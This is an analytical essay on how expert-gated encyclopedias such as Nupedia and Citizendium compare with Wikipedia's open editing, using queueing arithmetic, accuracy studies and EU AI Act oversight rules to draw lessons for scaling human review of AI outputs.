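# Lessons from expert-gated knowledge projects for scaling human oversight of AI

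## Expert gates, open editing and the oversight of AI

A collaborative knowledge project is an encyclopedia, database or body of software that many people build through small contributions. Each project needs a rule for how a contribution becomes part of the whole. Some use an expert gate, in which a contribution counts as published or certified only after a recognised expert approves it. Nupedia, an online encyclopedia that preceded Wikipedia, worked this way. Others, most famously Wikipedia, use open editing, in which anyone may change the content immediately and other people correct it afterwards. Many projects fall somewhere between the two.

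People who oversee AI systems face a similar decision about which outputs to trust, which to correct and which to use for further training. A language model can write far more than any group of specialists can read. Some of the knowledge projects have run for more than two decades, and researchers have studied their articles, queues and volunteers in detail. Their history is evidence about how to apply limited expert attention to a large amount of material.

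### Production and integration

In the early 2000s, the legal scholar Yochai Benkler wrote *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and the Nature of the Firm* to explain how volunteers had written software that competed with large companies' products. He called the arrangement peer production, in which people choose their own tasks instead of following prices or a manager's instructions. If a project can draw on 15,000 or 30,000 people, each needs to contribute very little, and the pleasure of taking part can be reward enough. The limits therefore come from whether the work divides into separate parts, how small those parts can be, and how much effort it takes to combine them, rather than from incentives.

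Benkler calls that last step integration, and it includes deciding which contributions are good enough to accept. Accepting a contribution is a separate job from producing it, and often falls to different people. Thousands may propose changes to the core of the Linux operating system, but its founder and a few lieutenants decide what goes in. Benkler noticed that hierarchy tends to return at this step. Instead of relying on a hierarchy, users of the news site Slashdot rated one another's comments, and some projects collect the same judgment from many people and average it. Integration could also take very little labor. When NASA asked tens of thousands of volunteers to map craters on Mars, software did most of the coordinating, and one part-time engineer ran the project with occasional advice from two scientists.

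This optimism depended on an unstated assumption that each contribution would take a person some time, which limited how many arrived. Generative AI removes that limit. The astronomer Peter Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, compares the effect on integration to an attack that floods a website with traffic. Maintainers of open-source software receive masses of worthless code changes and vulnerability reports, Wikipedia has prohibited nearly all contributions written with language models, and the preprint server arXiv has capped how often people may submit.

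Williams is writing a polemic, but some figures point the same way. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an analysis of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models raised their output by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on field and background. It also reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. The trade press linked that surge to AI drafting, but this is thin evidence about its cause. Whatever caused the surge, when drafting takes almost no effort, the scarce resource is the time of whoever must accept or reject the drafts.

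### Who reviews, and when

A project can choose who reviews its work separately from when the review happens, so expert review can take place before or after publication.

The legal scholar James Grimmelmann described moderation in terms of four choices, summarised in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022): whether people or software do the work, whether the rules are secret or open, whether moderators act before or after a contribution appears, and whether a dedicated group or the members at large moderate. These choices can be combined in any way. Whether reviewers need credentials is a separate question, though close to Grimmelmann's last choice. Combining it with timing gives six arrangements, all of which exist or have had serious advocates.

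| Who reviews | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Credentialed experts | Journal peer review | Harold Varmus's 1999 proposal for biomedicine: papers go online free and other scientists comment afterwards |
| Trusted members | Checks on new users' edits at the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange | Forum moderators who take down posted comments |
| People with no special standing | Squadbox, a tool with which friends screen a person's incoming messages | Ordinary editing on Wikipedia |

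Review before publication keeps a contribution hidden until a reviewer accepts it, so readers never see the vandalism that reviewers catch. Tran and colleagues explain that this takes reviewers' time and that contributors see no immediate result when they submit their work. Review after publication gives contributors an immediate result and lets others build on it, but readers see the damage until somebody repairs it, and some of it goes unnoticed for a long time.

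The expert gate is demanding because requiring credentials shrinks the pool of reviewers, while requiring approval before publication sends every item through that pool. An expert who reviews after publication can check only the items that look doubtful. Trusted volunteers can stop obvious vandalism before publication without knowing much about the subject.

Overseeing AI involves the same two choices of when to review and who should do it. A person may approve an output before it takes effect or check the records later. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can tell whether an output is right, from oversight experts, who are trained to spot how AI systems fail. A hospital could employ both, and they would catch different problems.

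### Four measures

Four measures make projects this different comparable. Quality is how accurate and complete the accepted items are when checked against a reference or an expert's verdict. Throughput is the number of items a project finishes in a given time. Backlog is the number of submitted items that nobody has reviewed yet. Attrition is the departure of contributors or reviewers.

A good score on one of these measures can hide a bad score on another. A project with a strict gate may show excellent quality because it has published almost nothing, which doesn't help readers looking for the missing articles. A short backlog may mean that reviewers are fast, or that people have stopped submitting. The effects of attrition tend to show up late. Tran and colleagues cite earlier findings that new contributors are especially sensitive to how a community receives their well-meant but often weak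 first efforts. Some of those newcomers would have become reviewers within a few years, so a project that drives them off to protect quality now may have fewer reviewers later.

### The arithmetic of queues

Backlog, arrivals and waiting time are tied together by a theorem, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. By Little's law, the average number of items in a system equals the average rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one spends there:

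L = λW

Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gave a short proof. Suppose N items pass through a queue over T days, and the queue is empty at the start and end. Let A be the total time, in days, that the items spend waiting. The average wait is A/N. The average number of items present is A/T, because each item adds one to the count for every day it waits. The arrival rate is N/T. Since A/T = (N/T) × (A/N), the average number of items present equals the arrival rate times the average wait, which is Little's law.

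By this law, a project that receives 50 articles a day and has an average of 1,000 unreviewed keeps its authors waiting 20 days on average. We can calculate this without timing any articles. The law holds whatever order reviewers take the items in, and it also applies separately to any class of items, such as first submissions by newcomers. Putting urgent cases at the front makes other cases wait longer. At a given arrival rate, the average wait falls only if the backlog falls.

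Little says that the law is for measurement and does not forecast anything. Predicting a wait requires a model of how items arrive and how long reviews take. The simplest model assumes a single reviewer (or a team that acts as one), random arrivals, and review times that vary randomly around an average. The average time from submission to decision is then 1/(capacity − arrivals). Suppose capacity is 100 items a day.

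| Arrivals per day | Average time to clear an item | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 day | 1 item |
| 90 | 0.1 day | 9 items |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 items |
| 101 | No stable average | Grows without limit, by about one item a day |

Between the second row and the third, arrivals rise by a tenth but the wait rises tenfold, because reviewers cannot save the idle hours of a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. With 90 arrivals a day, they have enough slack to recover from a busy spell, but with 99 they have hardly any. Attrition also reduces slack. If a project with 99 arrivals a day loses two reviewers out of a hundred, its one-day wait becomes a queue that never clears.

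Uneven review times make matters worse. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula for the average wait before work on an item begins:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, s is the average human time an item takes, and c² measures how widely that time varies (its variance divided by the square of its mean). Because of the middle factor, a few very slow items hold up everything behind them. Bartolucci and Vivo worry that AI assistance produces this pattern. The AI drafts quickly and most drafts need only a short check, but occasionally an error slips past the reviewer and later takes hours to repair.

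In a hypothetical example, a task done by hand always takes one hour. With AI, a reviewer spends 24 minutes on each draft, but one draft in twenty contains an error that escapes review and later takes up eight hours. The average human time per task drops to 48 minutes. Yet if one task arrives every two hours on average, the average wait rises from 30 minutes to about 92. If nineteen tasks arrive every twenty hours on average, the manual team is close to overload, and using AI reduces the wait from 9.5 hours to about 7.3. Whether faster drafting shortens the queue therefore depends on how close the team already is to its limit and how much time escaped errors take up.

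Real queues seldom grow forever, because something else changes first. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers under pressure rationally check less. They approve more low- and middling-risk drafts without checking them and spend less time on the risky ones. Overload then lowers quality, though the backlog may look fine. Bartolucci and Vivo derived this result rather than observing it in an office, but Naito cites similar evidence from patent offices. When a promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more, and the patents granted are less likely to be valid.

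Naito states the constraint as V × L ≤ C, meaning that the number of items multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If that load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed capacity delays the point at which reviewers fall behind by 2.6 years. Nobody knows whether such growth will last, and Naito presents the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The argument applies only where outsiders decide how much comes in, as at a patent office, which cannot refuse to look at applications. An AI developer who wants labels can choose how many outputs to send to the labellers, which is one reason the workload is easier to control in AI oversight than at an encyclopedia with open submissions.

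### How people check AI outputs

Developers train and evaluate models using labels, which are judgments attached to AI outputs. In a common form of training, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers train the main model to score well on those predictions. A limited number of human judgments, along with the mistakes in them, therefore shape an unlimited number of outputs. Developers often hire labellers through specialist firms. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), for example, relied on the company Surge AI to qualify, train and pay the participants in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*.

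Graded test sets use expertise once, when someone writes the questions and fixes the answers. Software can then grade any number of models without taking up experts' time. MMLU, one of the two tests that Bowman and colleagues used, consists of multiple-choice questions, largely from practice exams for students and professionals. But the method suits questions with settled answers, and a model's exam results may be a poor guide to how it performs for customers.

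Reviewers can audit an AI system by checking a sample of its live outputs to estimate how often it fails and in what ways. This takes much less reviewing than a gate. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, whether the system has produced ten thousand outputs or ten million. However, errors outside the sample remain uncorrected, and rare failures require huge samples. To rule out a failure rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 outputs without finding a failure. Auditors of whole models partly get around this by designing tasks to provoke the failures they fear.

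Where an AI system acts as well as writes, a person may have to approve individual actions, which is a gate in the full sense. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, along with records of how old the queue is, how many approvals a reviewer gives per hour, how often reviewers overrule the system and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. It does not include reviewer attrition among these records. When the load exceeds the limit, the operator should slow the system, pause its less important agents or add reviewers.

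All these methods assume that the checker can recognise a good answer. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on work they could not check unaided or in full. Bowman and colleagues defined the goal as supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. To study it, they adopted an approach that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work from the model without the experts' help, and the experts judge at the end how well they did. In their small trial, participants who could question an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the assistant alone or participants working without it.

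Having too much output to review in full is a different problem from having output that experts cannot judge unaided. An encyclopedia editor with a thousand articles waiting could judge any one of them in an afternoon. The history of knowledge projects is therefore mostly relevant to the problem of volume, and less so to outputs that no available expert can judge even with unlimited time.

### Why law and policy rest on human review

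Legislators rely heavily on human reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime for automated decisions relies on, from the right to human intervention in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation to Article 14 of its AI Act. In its risk management framework, the US standards agency NIST asks organisations to define and document their oversight processes.

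Article 14 covers what the Act calls high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among the uses of such systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the rules on most stand-alone high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

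One reason to rely on people is that other safeguards leave gaps. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. The other reason is accountability, because a court or an injured person needs somebody who understood the system and could have changed the outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a manager who can do neither does not fill that role, even if the organisation chart assigns it to them.

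Naito objects that such mandates specify what reviewers must do but not how they are to keep up with the volume. This seems right as far as it goes, but Article 14 requires less item-by-item checking than the objection suggests. It requires people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification. Two people must confirm each of those results, except in police and border work where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. In other cases, the oversight measures must be commensurate with the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, which leaves room for sampling and review after the fact.

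The harder problem may be finding out whether the oversight is real. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not merely be present. A regulator cannot easily judge that ability from outside. If a reviewer always agrees with the system, the system may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped reading, and the approval log looks the same in both cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that organisations ask reviewers for a written reason when they agree as well as when they disagree, and re-examine a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping.

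## Encyclopedias that required expert approval: Nupedia, Citizendium and Scholarpedia

In 1999 the internet entrepreneur Jimmy Wales wanted to create a free encyclopedia that volunteers would write, much as programmers wrote open-source software. His company, Bomis, paid for the project, and early in 2000 he hired Larry Sanger, who was finishing a doctorate in philosophy, to run it. In *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia*, Sanger recalls believing from the start that no encyclopedia could be credible without expert oversight. He thought Nupedia also needed an unusually rigorous process because anyone could offer to write for it. He worked out the rules with a volunteer Advisory Board, most of whose members had doctorates.

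### Nupedia's seven steps

Nupedia's *Editorial Policy Guidelines* (2000) set out the route that every article had to take:

1. Assignment: the editor for the subject, such as chemistry or philosophy, decided whether the person proposing an article was qualified to write it.
2. Finding a lead reviewer: the editor looked for an expert on the topic, inside or outside the project.
3. Lead review: the writer and the reviewer exchanged comments on a private web page without knowing each other's names, until the reviewer either rejected the article or judged it nearly good enough.
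4. Open review: the draft went onto a public page where anyone could comment. The editor, the lead reviewer and at least one more expert all had to approve it. An article on God might go through this step twice, once for religion and once for philosophy.
5. Lead copyediting: the writer chose two copyeditors, who worked one after the other and both had to approve the text.
6. Open copyediting: the public had at least a week to point out remaining mistakes, and then the same two copyeditors approved the text again.
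7. Final approval and markup: the subject editor approved the article once more, somebody formatted it for the web, and it appeared on the site.

A Nupedia article needed ten approvals from at least five people besides its writer. Three of those approvals had to come from the subject editor. The approvers were volunteers, and Nupedia thanked them by crediting them on the article and giving them a T-shirt or coffee cup.

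Nupedia told its editors to insist on an expert writer only if an expert would write a significantly better article. It did not equate expertise with a particular degree. For example, someone with a master's degree and a dozen peer-reviewed articles on Victor Hugo could write about Hugo, though probably not about nineteenth-century French literature as a whole. Three experts still had to approve each article, whoever wrote it.

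Nupedia approved its first article, on atonality in music, in the summer of 2000. By the early winter of 2001, Sanger writes, it had approved about 25, and he vaguely recalls more than 150 drafts at earlier stages. In *How many articles did Nupedia have?!?*, Reagle checked the final total against a saved copy of the site's list. He found 27 articles on 24 topics, because three of the articles were short versions of longer ones.

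Nupedia completed about 25 articles in 18 months. At that rate, it would have taken 60 years to reach its near-term goal of 1,000 articles and nine years to clear its 150 drafts, though the second figure may be too high because some drafts had presumably been abandoned. The project did not lack interested people, since its announcement list had about 2,000 subscribers in January 2001. Many of them had no credentials but could still write or copyedit. Sanger says that most found it painful to get an article through.

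### The wiki that the Advisory Board refused

In the fall of 2000 Sanger proposed several simpler systems. He recalls Wales replying each time that they would need too much expensive programming. Then, over dinner on 2 January 2001, a friend told Sanger about wikis, websites whose pages any visitor can edit. A wiki needed hardly any programming. Sanger planned to have the public write drafts on one, which would then enter Nupedia's review process.

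The wiki opened on 10 January as part of Nupedia, but a clear majority of the Advisory Board wanted nothing to do with it. It reopened on 15 January under its own name, Wikipedia. It had about 600 articles by the end of January, 1,300 in March, 2,300 in April and 3,900 in May.

These totals include every Wikipedia article somebody had written, whereas Nupedia's includes only articles that three experts had approved. It is fairer to compare them with Nupedia's drafts, but there were only about 150 of those after nearly two years. The approval process therefore discouraged people from starting articles as well as delaying finished ones. Sanger says that the Advisory Board came to accept this, and that the system's complexity was the main reason its own members were not starting articles. Several of Wikipedia's most important early contributors had come from Nupedia, so a difference in talent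 is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

### Complexity, money or the gate itself

Sanger blames Nupedia's failure on its complex process and on a lack of money and attention. He still thinks he was right to want experts in charge, but wrong to add a rigorous process that their oversight made redundant and to assume that volunteers would patiently work through it.

The order of events supports Sanger's explanation about complexity more than his explanation about money. By December 2000, he and Wales had already concluded that a seven-step process would be too slow, even with a new web-based system to manage it. Wikipedia did not yet exist, and Bomis was still paying Sanger, as well as a programmer and an assistant who recruited volunteers. Wales later put the cost of the first 18 months at more than $250,000. That is more than $10,000 for each of the 24 topics Nupedia ever finished, though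 much of the money went on software and recruitment that later articles could have used. The later lack of money explains why nobody fixed the process, which was already slow while Bomis was funding it.

Nupedia's process proved harder to repair than the organisers had expected. Three days after Wikipedia's launch, one of them defended the strict rules in *GNUPedia* (2001), a mailing-list discussion with supporters of another free encyclopedia. The organiser wrote that if production turned out to be too slow, opening up the process later would be easier than repairing a damaged reputation. But the rules had attracted editors and reviewers who were strongly committed to rigour and who had to agree to any change. They did not seriously consider one until most of 2001 had passed, after months of uncomfortable comparison with Wikipedia. In the summer Sanger opened a closely managed wiki for Nupedia,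 called the Chalkboard, but hardly anyone used it. People who wanted to write on a wiki went to Wikipedia, and most of Nupedia's experts did not see the need for one.

Around the end of the year, the Advisory Board finally accepted a two-step process like that of many academic journals. An editor would read each submission and pass the promising ones to a reviewer, who would accept or reject them. Nupedia never put this into effect. Wikipedia was taking up Sanger's time, and Bomis, which was losing money after the dot-com crash, soon laid him off. He believes the simpler system would have produced thousands of articles very quickly. That seems unlikely, because every article would still have needed an editor and a reviewer, and Nupedia had only about 150 drafts for them to review. The two-step process might well have multiplied its output, but thousands of articles would also have required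 thousands of writers willing to wait for a decision.

Clay Shirky, a writer on online communities, argued in 2006 that Nupedia failed because it required expert approval, and he predicted that Sanger's next encyclopedia, Citizendium, would fail too.

### Citizendium's lighter gate

Sanger announced Citizendium in September 2006 and opened it to the public in March 2007. It began as a copy of Wikipedia, but in January 2007 he had the unchanged articles deleted. Members had to register under their real names. Most were called authors, and their edits appeared at once. Members with recognised expertise in a subject were called editors, and they could settle disputes about its content with decisions that authors had to follow.

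Unlike Nupedia, Citizendium let the public read articles that no expert had checked. Experts controlled only which articles gained "approved" status. *Lessons from Citizendium*, a conference talk by the Wikipedia editor Tilman Bayer (HaeB, 2009), explains that a single editor could approve an article if he or she had not worked on it. Otherwise, three editors had to agree. The procedure did not require systematic fact-checking. After approval, Citizendium locked the page and moved further work to a separate draft, according to *Update on Citizendium* (2008) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper.

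This was a far lighter procedure than Nupedia's, and it still certified very little.

| Date | Articles | Approved articles |
|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | About 2,400 | 31 |
| May 2008 | More than 6,500 | 65 |
| August 2009 | About 12,000 | 113 |

Over those two years, members added about 117 articles for every one that the editors approved. In October 2007 Sanger predicted that the rate of article creation would at least double every year, giving 100,000 articles by 2011 and a million by 2015. He thought it very unlikely that Citizendium would go on creating 14 articles a day indefinitely, but the rate stayed at roughly 12 to 14. The median article length also fell, from 562 words in July 2007 to 339 the following April, partly because Sanger had encouraged members to start very brief articles.

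Authors could write without approval, so approval was not the main cause of this slow growth. The visible queue was at registration. The Signpost's *Report on Citizendium* (2007) found that dozens of people were waiting for accounts and only about two a day were joining, a rate that had fallen considerably every month since March. The number of people making a first edit was a third to a half of the number of new accounts, which the Signpost attributed to the delay. In reply, a Citizendium member called registration the project's bottleneck and promised a faster system. The registration checks left the site with virtually no vandalism, but they were off-putting and easy to fool. According to HaeB, one of the site's moderators had seen the requirements deter valuable contributors, yet was confident that he could register his cat.

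The German encyclopedia Wikiweise stalled in much the same way without an expert gate, which helps to separate the effect of requiring real names from that of requiring experts. A former Wikipedia administrator founded it in 2005, with compulsory real names and stricter standards than Wikipedia's, but no formal role for experts. It grew from 2,100 articles in February 2006 to 5,200 two years later, then added only 1,100 more in the next 18 months. Edits fell from about 20 a day to about eight.

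Both projects also had to compete with Wikipedia, which already had many readers. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Conservapedia, a conservative encyclopedia that started at about the same time as Citizendium, had about 15,000 articles by July 2007. But Conservapedia had a political audience, and the same Citizendium member objected that many of its edits seemed to concern vandalism. Three small sites are too few to be sure, but they suggest that obstacles to joining limited Citizendium's growth more than the approval of finished articles did. O'Neil, in *Shirky and Sanger, or the costs of crowdsourcing*, similarly describes the drawback of Citizendium's model as a recruitment deficit. Newcomers to Wikipedia could start immediately and knew that many people would read what they wrote.

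### Errors in approved articles

Citizendium's front page described its approved articles as reliable and of world-class quality. HaeB read some of them and listed 23 errors, or groups of errors, in 17 articles, about 14% of those approved by November 2009. Around half of the entries were misspellings and similar slips, but others were serious. The article on complex numbers gave a wrong geometric interpretation of division for 813 days. A mistake in the article on Henry's law, which concerns gases dissolved in liquids, reversed the intended meaning for 215 days.

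HaeB acknowledges that he did not sample articles systematically. His list therefore shows that at least 14% of approved articles had contained some error, but it cannot be used to estimate the total number of errors or be compared with the error rates researchers have measured for Wikipedia. HaeB was also speaking to a conference of Wikipedians, though he was not hostile and found most of the approved articles well written.

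The list does clearly show how hard it was to correct a mistake after approval. Approved pages were locked to protect them from vandals, which also prevented everyone else from correcting the experts' mistakes. In the articles on the Crystal Palace and the bacteriologist Frederick Twort, somebody had already fixed the error in the draft, but the approved pages still showed the old text about 900 days after the error entered it.

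Even a mistake that everybody agreed was urgent had to go through several people. The complex number article had multiplication where it should have had addition, and an occasional contributor corrected the draft. An editor saw the correction and told the person who handled approvals, who emailed the editor who had nominated the article and then changed the approved page. This took three days, which is reasonable for an encyclopedia, but it depended on everyone in the chain responding. People outside the project had an even harder time. In August 2007 a biochemist who edited Wikipedia pointed out that Citizendium's article on DNA still had an error that Wikipedia had fixed in February. He later wrote that he had also tried Citizendium's forum, where somebody deleted his post.

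Approval and correction therefore need separate processes. Experts may have to approve a page, but readers without credentials can report errors in it, and someone has to be responsible for acting on those reports. The same applies to the fixed answers in a test set for AI models, because every later use of the set repeats any mistake in them.

### Deference to people or to contributions

Shirky's argument was about whom or what a community should trust. The Institute for the Future of the Book quotes the central passage in *a fork in the road II*. Shirky had rewritten part of Wikipedia's article on the Menger sponge, a mathematical shape, and nobody had changed his version. He took this to mean the other editors were deferring to his contribution, not to him. Their deference was provisional, since any of them could edit the page the next day. On Citizendium, by contrast, members would defer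 to people because of credentials those people had earned elsewhere before contributing anything.

Boing Boing's *Clay Shirky* (2006) summarizes another part of the argument. Shirky saw expertise as something other people confer, not a measurable quantity, so he thought an expert-led encyclopedia would get stuck in endless disputes over who qualified. Sanger had already been through such a dispute in Wikipedia's early days, when a contributor challenged his authority and he defended it more and more vigorously.

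Rough Type's *What will kill Citizendium* argued almost the opposite, that Sanger had too little faith in expertise and had made experts earn their standing through a vague bureaucracy. A reader's comment on the post improved on both positions by suggesting that expertise might be measurable in principle, but that being recognised as an expert depends on other people. A project that admits only experts has to select them by that recognition.

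Citizendium's article on homeopathy showed what can go wrong when a recognized expert is not a reliable one. A leading advocate of homeopathy, whom Wikipedia had banned from editing on the subject, wrote much of the article, and Citizendium's editors approved it. When some members protested that it was biased, the moderators stepped in several times against the harsher critics. They banned one critic, who had asked for the approval to be withdrawn, indefinitely for unprofessional conduct. In October 2009 members revised the article, apparently taking somewhat more account of mainstream medicine.

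This could happen without anyone cheating. The people with the most experience and formal standing in homeopathy are mostly homeopaths, so a rule that assigns each subject to its own specialists will tend to give homeopathy to its supporters. Bringing in experts from neighbouring fields helps to some extent. A practising chiropractor led the work on Citizendium's approved articles about chiropractic, and the Signpost describes the result as a compromise with several physicians. Still, a Wikipedia editor who reviewed the site's chiropractic and homeopathy articles in 2009 found mainstream opinion confined to a fairly small section of criticism. Organisations that hire experts to judge AI outputs must also choose which fields to recruit from, and that choice may determine the verdict on a disputed question before anyone reads the output.

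Citizendium also lost some of its critics because of its rules on conduct. It banned a member with a doctorate in philosophy who had called a colleague's writing on scientific method absurd. In a private exchange with Sanger, he complained that the project cared about people and not about content, which was close to Shirky's point. HaeB does not judge whose version of the article was better, but concludes that strict enforcement of civility can drive away highly competent people.

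HaeB thinks the lack of growth and the uncorrected errors support some of what Shirky said. Shirky predicted the outcome correctly, but there is less evidence of the mechanism he expected. Although people quarrelled over authority, the project seems to have suffered more from a shortage of people than from arguments about their qualifications.

Sanger still rejects the standard account of Citizendium's failure. In *A few notes about Wikipedia's article "Citizendium"*, Sanger (2026) declares his bias as the founder and points out that volunteers wrote more than 15,000 decent articles from scratch on almost no money, while Wikipedia received tens and later hundreds of millions of dollars a year in donations. He says that a campaign of attacks in the early months forced the project to make people request accounts, which abruptly stopped its growth. He also attributes a recent fall in the number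 of articles, from about 17,950 to 16,440, to the removal of poor material. These are reasonable points, and a small encyclopedia can be worth having. But in 2009 experts had never approved about 99% of Citizendium's articles, so the articles are better evidence for what volunteers can write under their real names than for the value of expert approval.

Citizendium eventually gave up its own system of government. In September 2015, only seven people had edited it in the previous 30 days. In November 2016, members voted to abolish the charter and governing council and to decide matters by discussion and consensus, as Wikipedia does. Nine people voted, and nobody stood for managing editor.

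### Gated encyclopedias that lasted

Expert gates do not always lead to this. Scholarpedia and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy have survived, and both have stricter gates than Citizendium's, because experts must approve an article before the public can read it.

The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich founded Scholarpedia in 2006. It concentrates on a few scientific fields, such as computational neuroscience, dynamical systems and physics. Editors invite most of the authors, and anonymous reviewers must approve each article before it appears. The author then usually becomes the article's curator, who approves or rejects later edits, so each article has a named person responsible for corrections. Researchers can cite the articles like journal papers, which gives authors a professional reason to write them. By May 2009, Scholarpedia's authors included sixteen Nobel laureates and four winners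 of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

Scholarpedia had 1,816 peer-reviewed articles in December 2022, many times Nupedia's total, but it had gained only four in the previous 13 months. It published seven in 2024. Scholarpedia still requires expert approval. Since 2011 it has let anyone propose an article if an editor or curator sponsors it, but this has not prevented the slowdown.

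The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has done better. It began in 1995 as two text files on the philosopher Edward Zalta's computer, one on Turing machines and one on the logician Gottlob Frege. Weinberg (2026) reports these details in *The SEP*, citing a *New Yorker* profile that calls the encyclopedia the preeminent reference work in philosophy. By its own count, it had nearly 1,800 entries in the summer of 2023. Its subject editors commission each entry from a specialist, who is also expected to keep it up to date. Members of the editorial board referee new entries and substantial revisions before publication.

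Much of the difference between the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Nupedia is in administration. The Stanford encyclopedia's software tracks the state of every entry, works out who owes work and when, and emails reminders. When an author revises an entry, the referee sees the old and new versions side by side with the changes highlighted. This lets a very small staff manage the whole process. Between 1998 and 2008 the project received grants totalling about $1.8 million, mostly from US public agencies. It now lists Stanford University, member libraries and individual donors among its supporters.

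Paid staff and credit for authors don't fully explain its success, because Nupedia also had a paid editor-in-chief and gave its writers bylines. But Nupedia's money ran out after two years, and a byline in an unknown encyclopedia was worth little to an academic. Its experts also had to approve the same text repeatedly. With only two lasting examples, we can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

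Scope is easier to assess. From 1995 to 2023 the Stanford encyclopedia added an average of about 64 entries a year, which is enough to cover philosophy well. Nupedia aimed to become the largest encyclopedia in history, and at that rate it would have needed more than 1,500 years to reach 100,000 entries. A slow gated project can still come close to finishing its task if its scope is narrow, but a general encyclopedia working at the same speed would look like a failure.

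The work continues even when the collection is nearly complete. *Online Philosophy Resources Weekly Update* (Weinberg, 2026) lists two new entries and five revised ones in one November update, and the next update, also in November, lists one new entry and seven revised ones. If those weeks were typical, the encyclopedia would revise each entry about once every six years, and four-fifths of what its referees approved would be revisions. Citizendium's editors, by contrast, could approve an article and leave it, so a wrong account of division remained on an approved page for more than two years.

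## Wikipedia: accuracy and loss of newcomers under open editing

By December 2005 Wikipedia had close to four million articles, none of which had needed an expert's approval. The English edition was adding about 1,500 articles a day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy took 28 years to publish a little over 1,500 entries, although a new Wikipedia article might be only a few sentences long.

This speed would matter little if the articles were mostly wrong. That month, the journal *Nature* published the first comparison in which experts reviewed science articles from both Wikipedia and *Encyclopædia Britannica*, which scholars write and paid editors check.

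### The comparison with Britannica

Nature's news staff chose topics from a wide range of sciences and sent each pair of articles, one from each website, to a specialist. The specialists did not know which article came from which encyclopedia. They looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements. Nature sent out 50 pairs and received usable reviews of 42, which the journalists went through to count the mistakes.

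| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, omissions and misleading statements | 162 | 123 |
| Average per article | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Serious errors, such as misinterpreting an important concept | 4 | 4 |

Wikipedia's articles had about a third more mistakes than Britannica's. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors, but this is weak evidence that they were equally prone to them. With so few errors, a tie would not be surprising even if one encyclopedia made them twice as often as the other. Error counts also varied widely between articles. The worst pair was on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev, where a historian of science found 19 errors in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica. Several reviewers also found the Wikipedia article they reviewed confusing and badly organised, which the error count did not measure.

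Britannica demanded a retraction. According to Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006), one reviewer had seen only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, and so reported omissions that the rest of the article covered. Another had received passages from two different articles, which Nature had joined with text of its own. Some texts came from Britannica's yearbooks or its encyclopedia for students. Nature had also accepted its reviewers' claims without checking them, including a mistaken correction to Britannica's spelling of an Italian town's name.

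Nature (2006) refused to retract. It replied that it had compared what the two websites offered and had shortened a few articles from both, and that because reviewers did not know the source, any mistakes they made would have affected both encyclopedias alike.

Blinding addresses the complaint about unchecked claims well, but not the one about excerpts. Shortening a long article creates false omissions that count against the encyclopedia it came from, even if the reviewer doesn't know which one that is. Nature also pointed out that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points. If Britannica was right about all of those, at least 62 mistakes remained in its 42 articles, and Wikipedia had up to 2.6 times as many. That is an extreme case, because nobody similarly challenged the 162 points against Wikipedia. On either count, expert authors and editors reduced the number of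 mistakes but left many in place.

Auditors of AI outputs can run into both problems when they use expert verdicts as the reference. They can reduce the problems by showing the experts whole outputs and asking a second expert to check a sample of the verdicts.

### Differences between articles

Nature's sample was small and covered only science. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that only 14,072 articles across Wikipedia, or 0.36%, had earned the community's "good" rating, and that articles on core topics were often poor. An article without the rating may still be accurate, so these findings are better evidence of how finished the encyclopedia was than of how often it was wrong.

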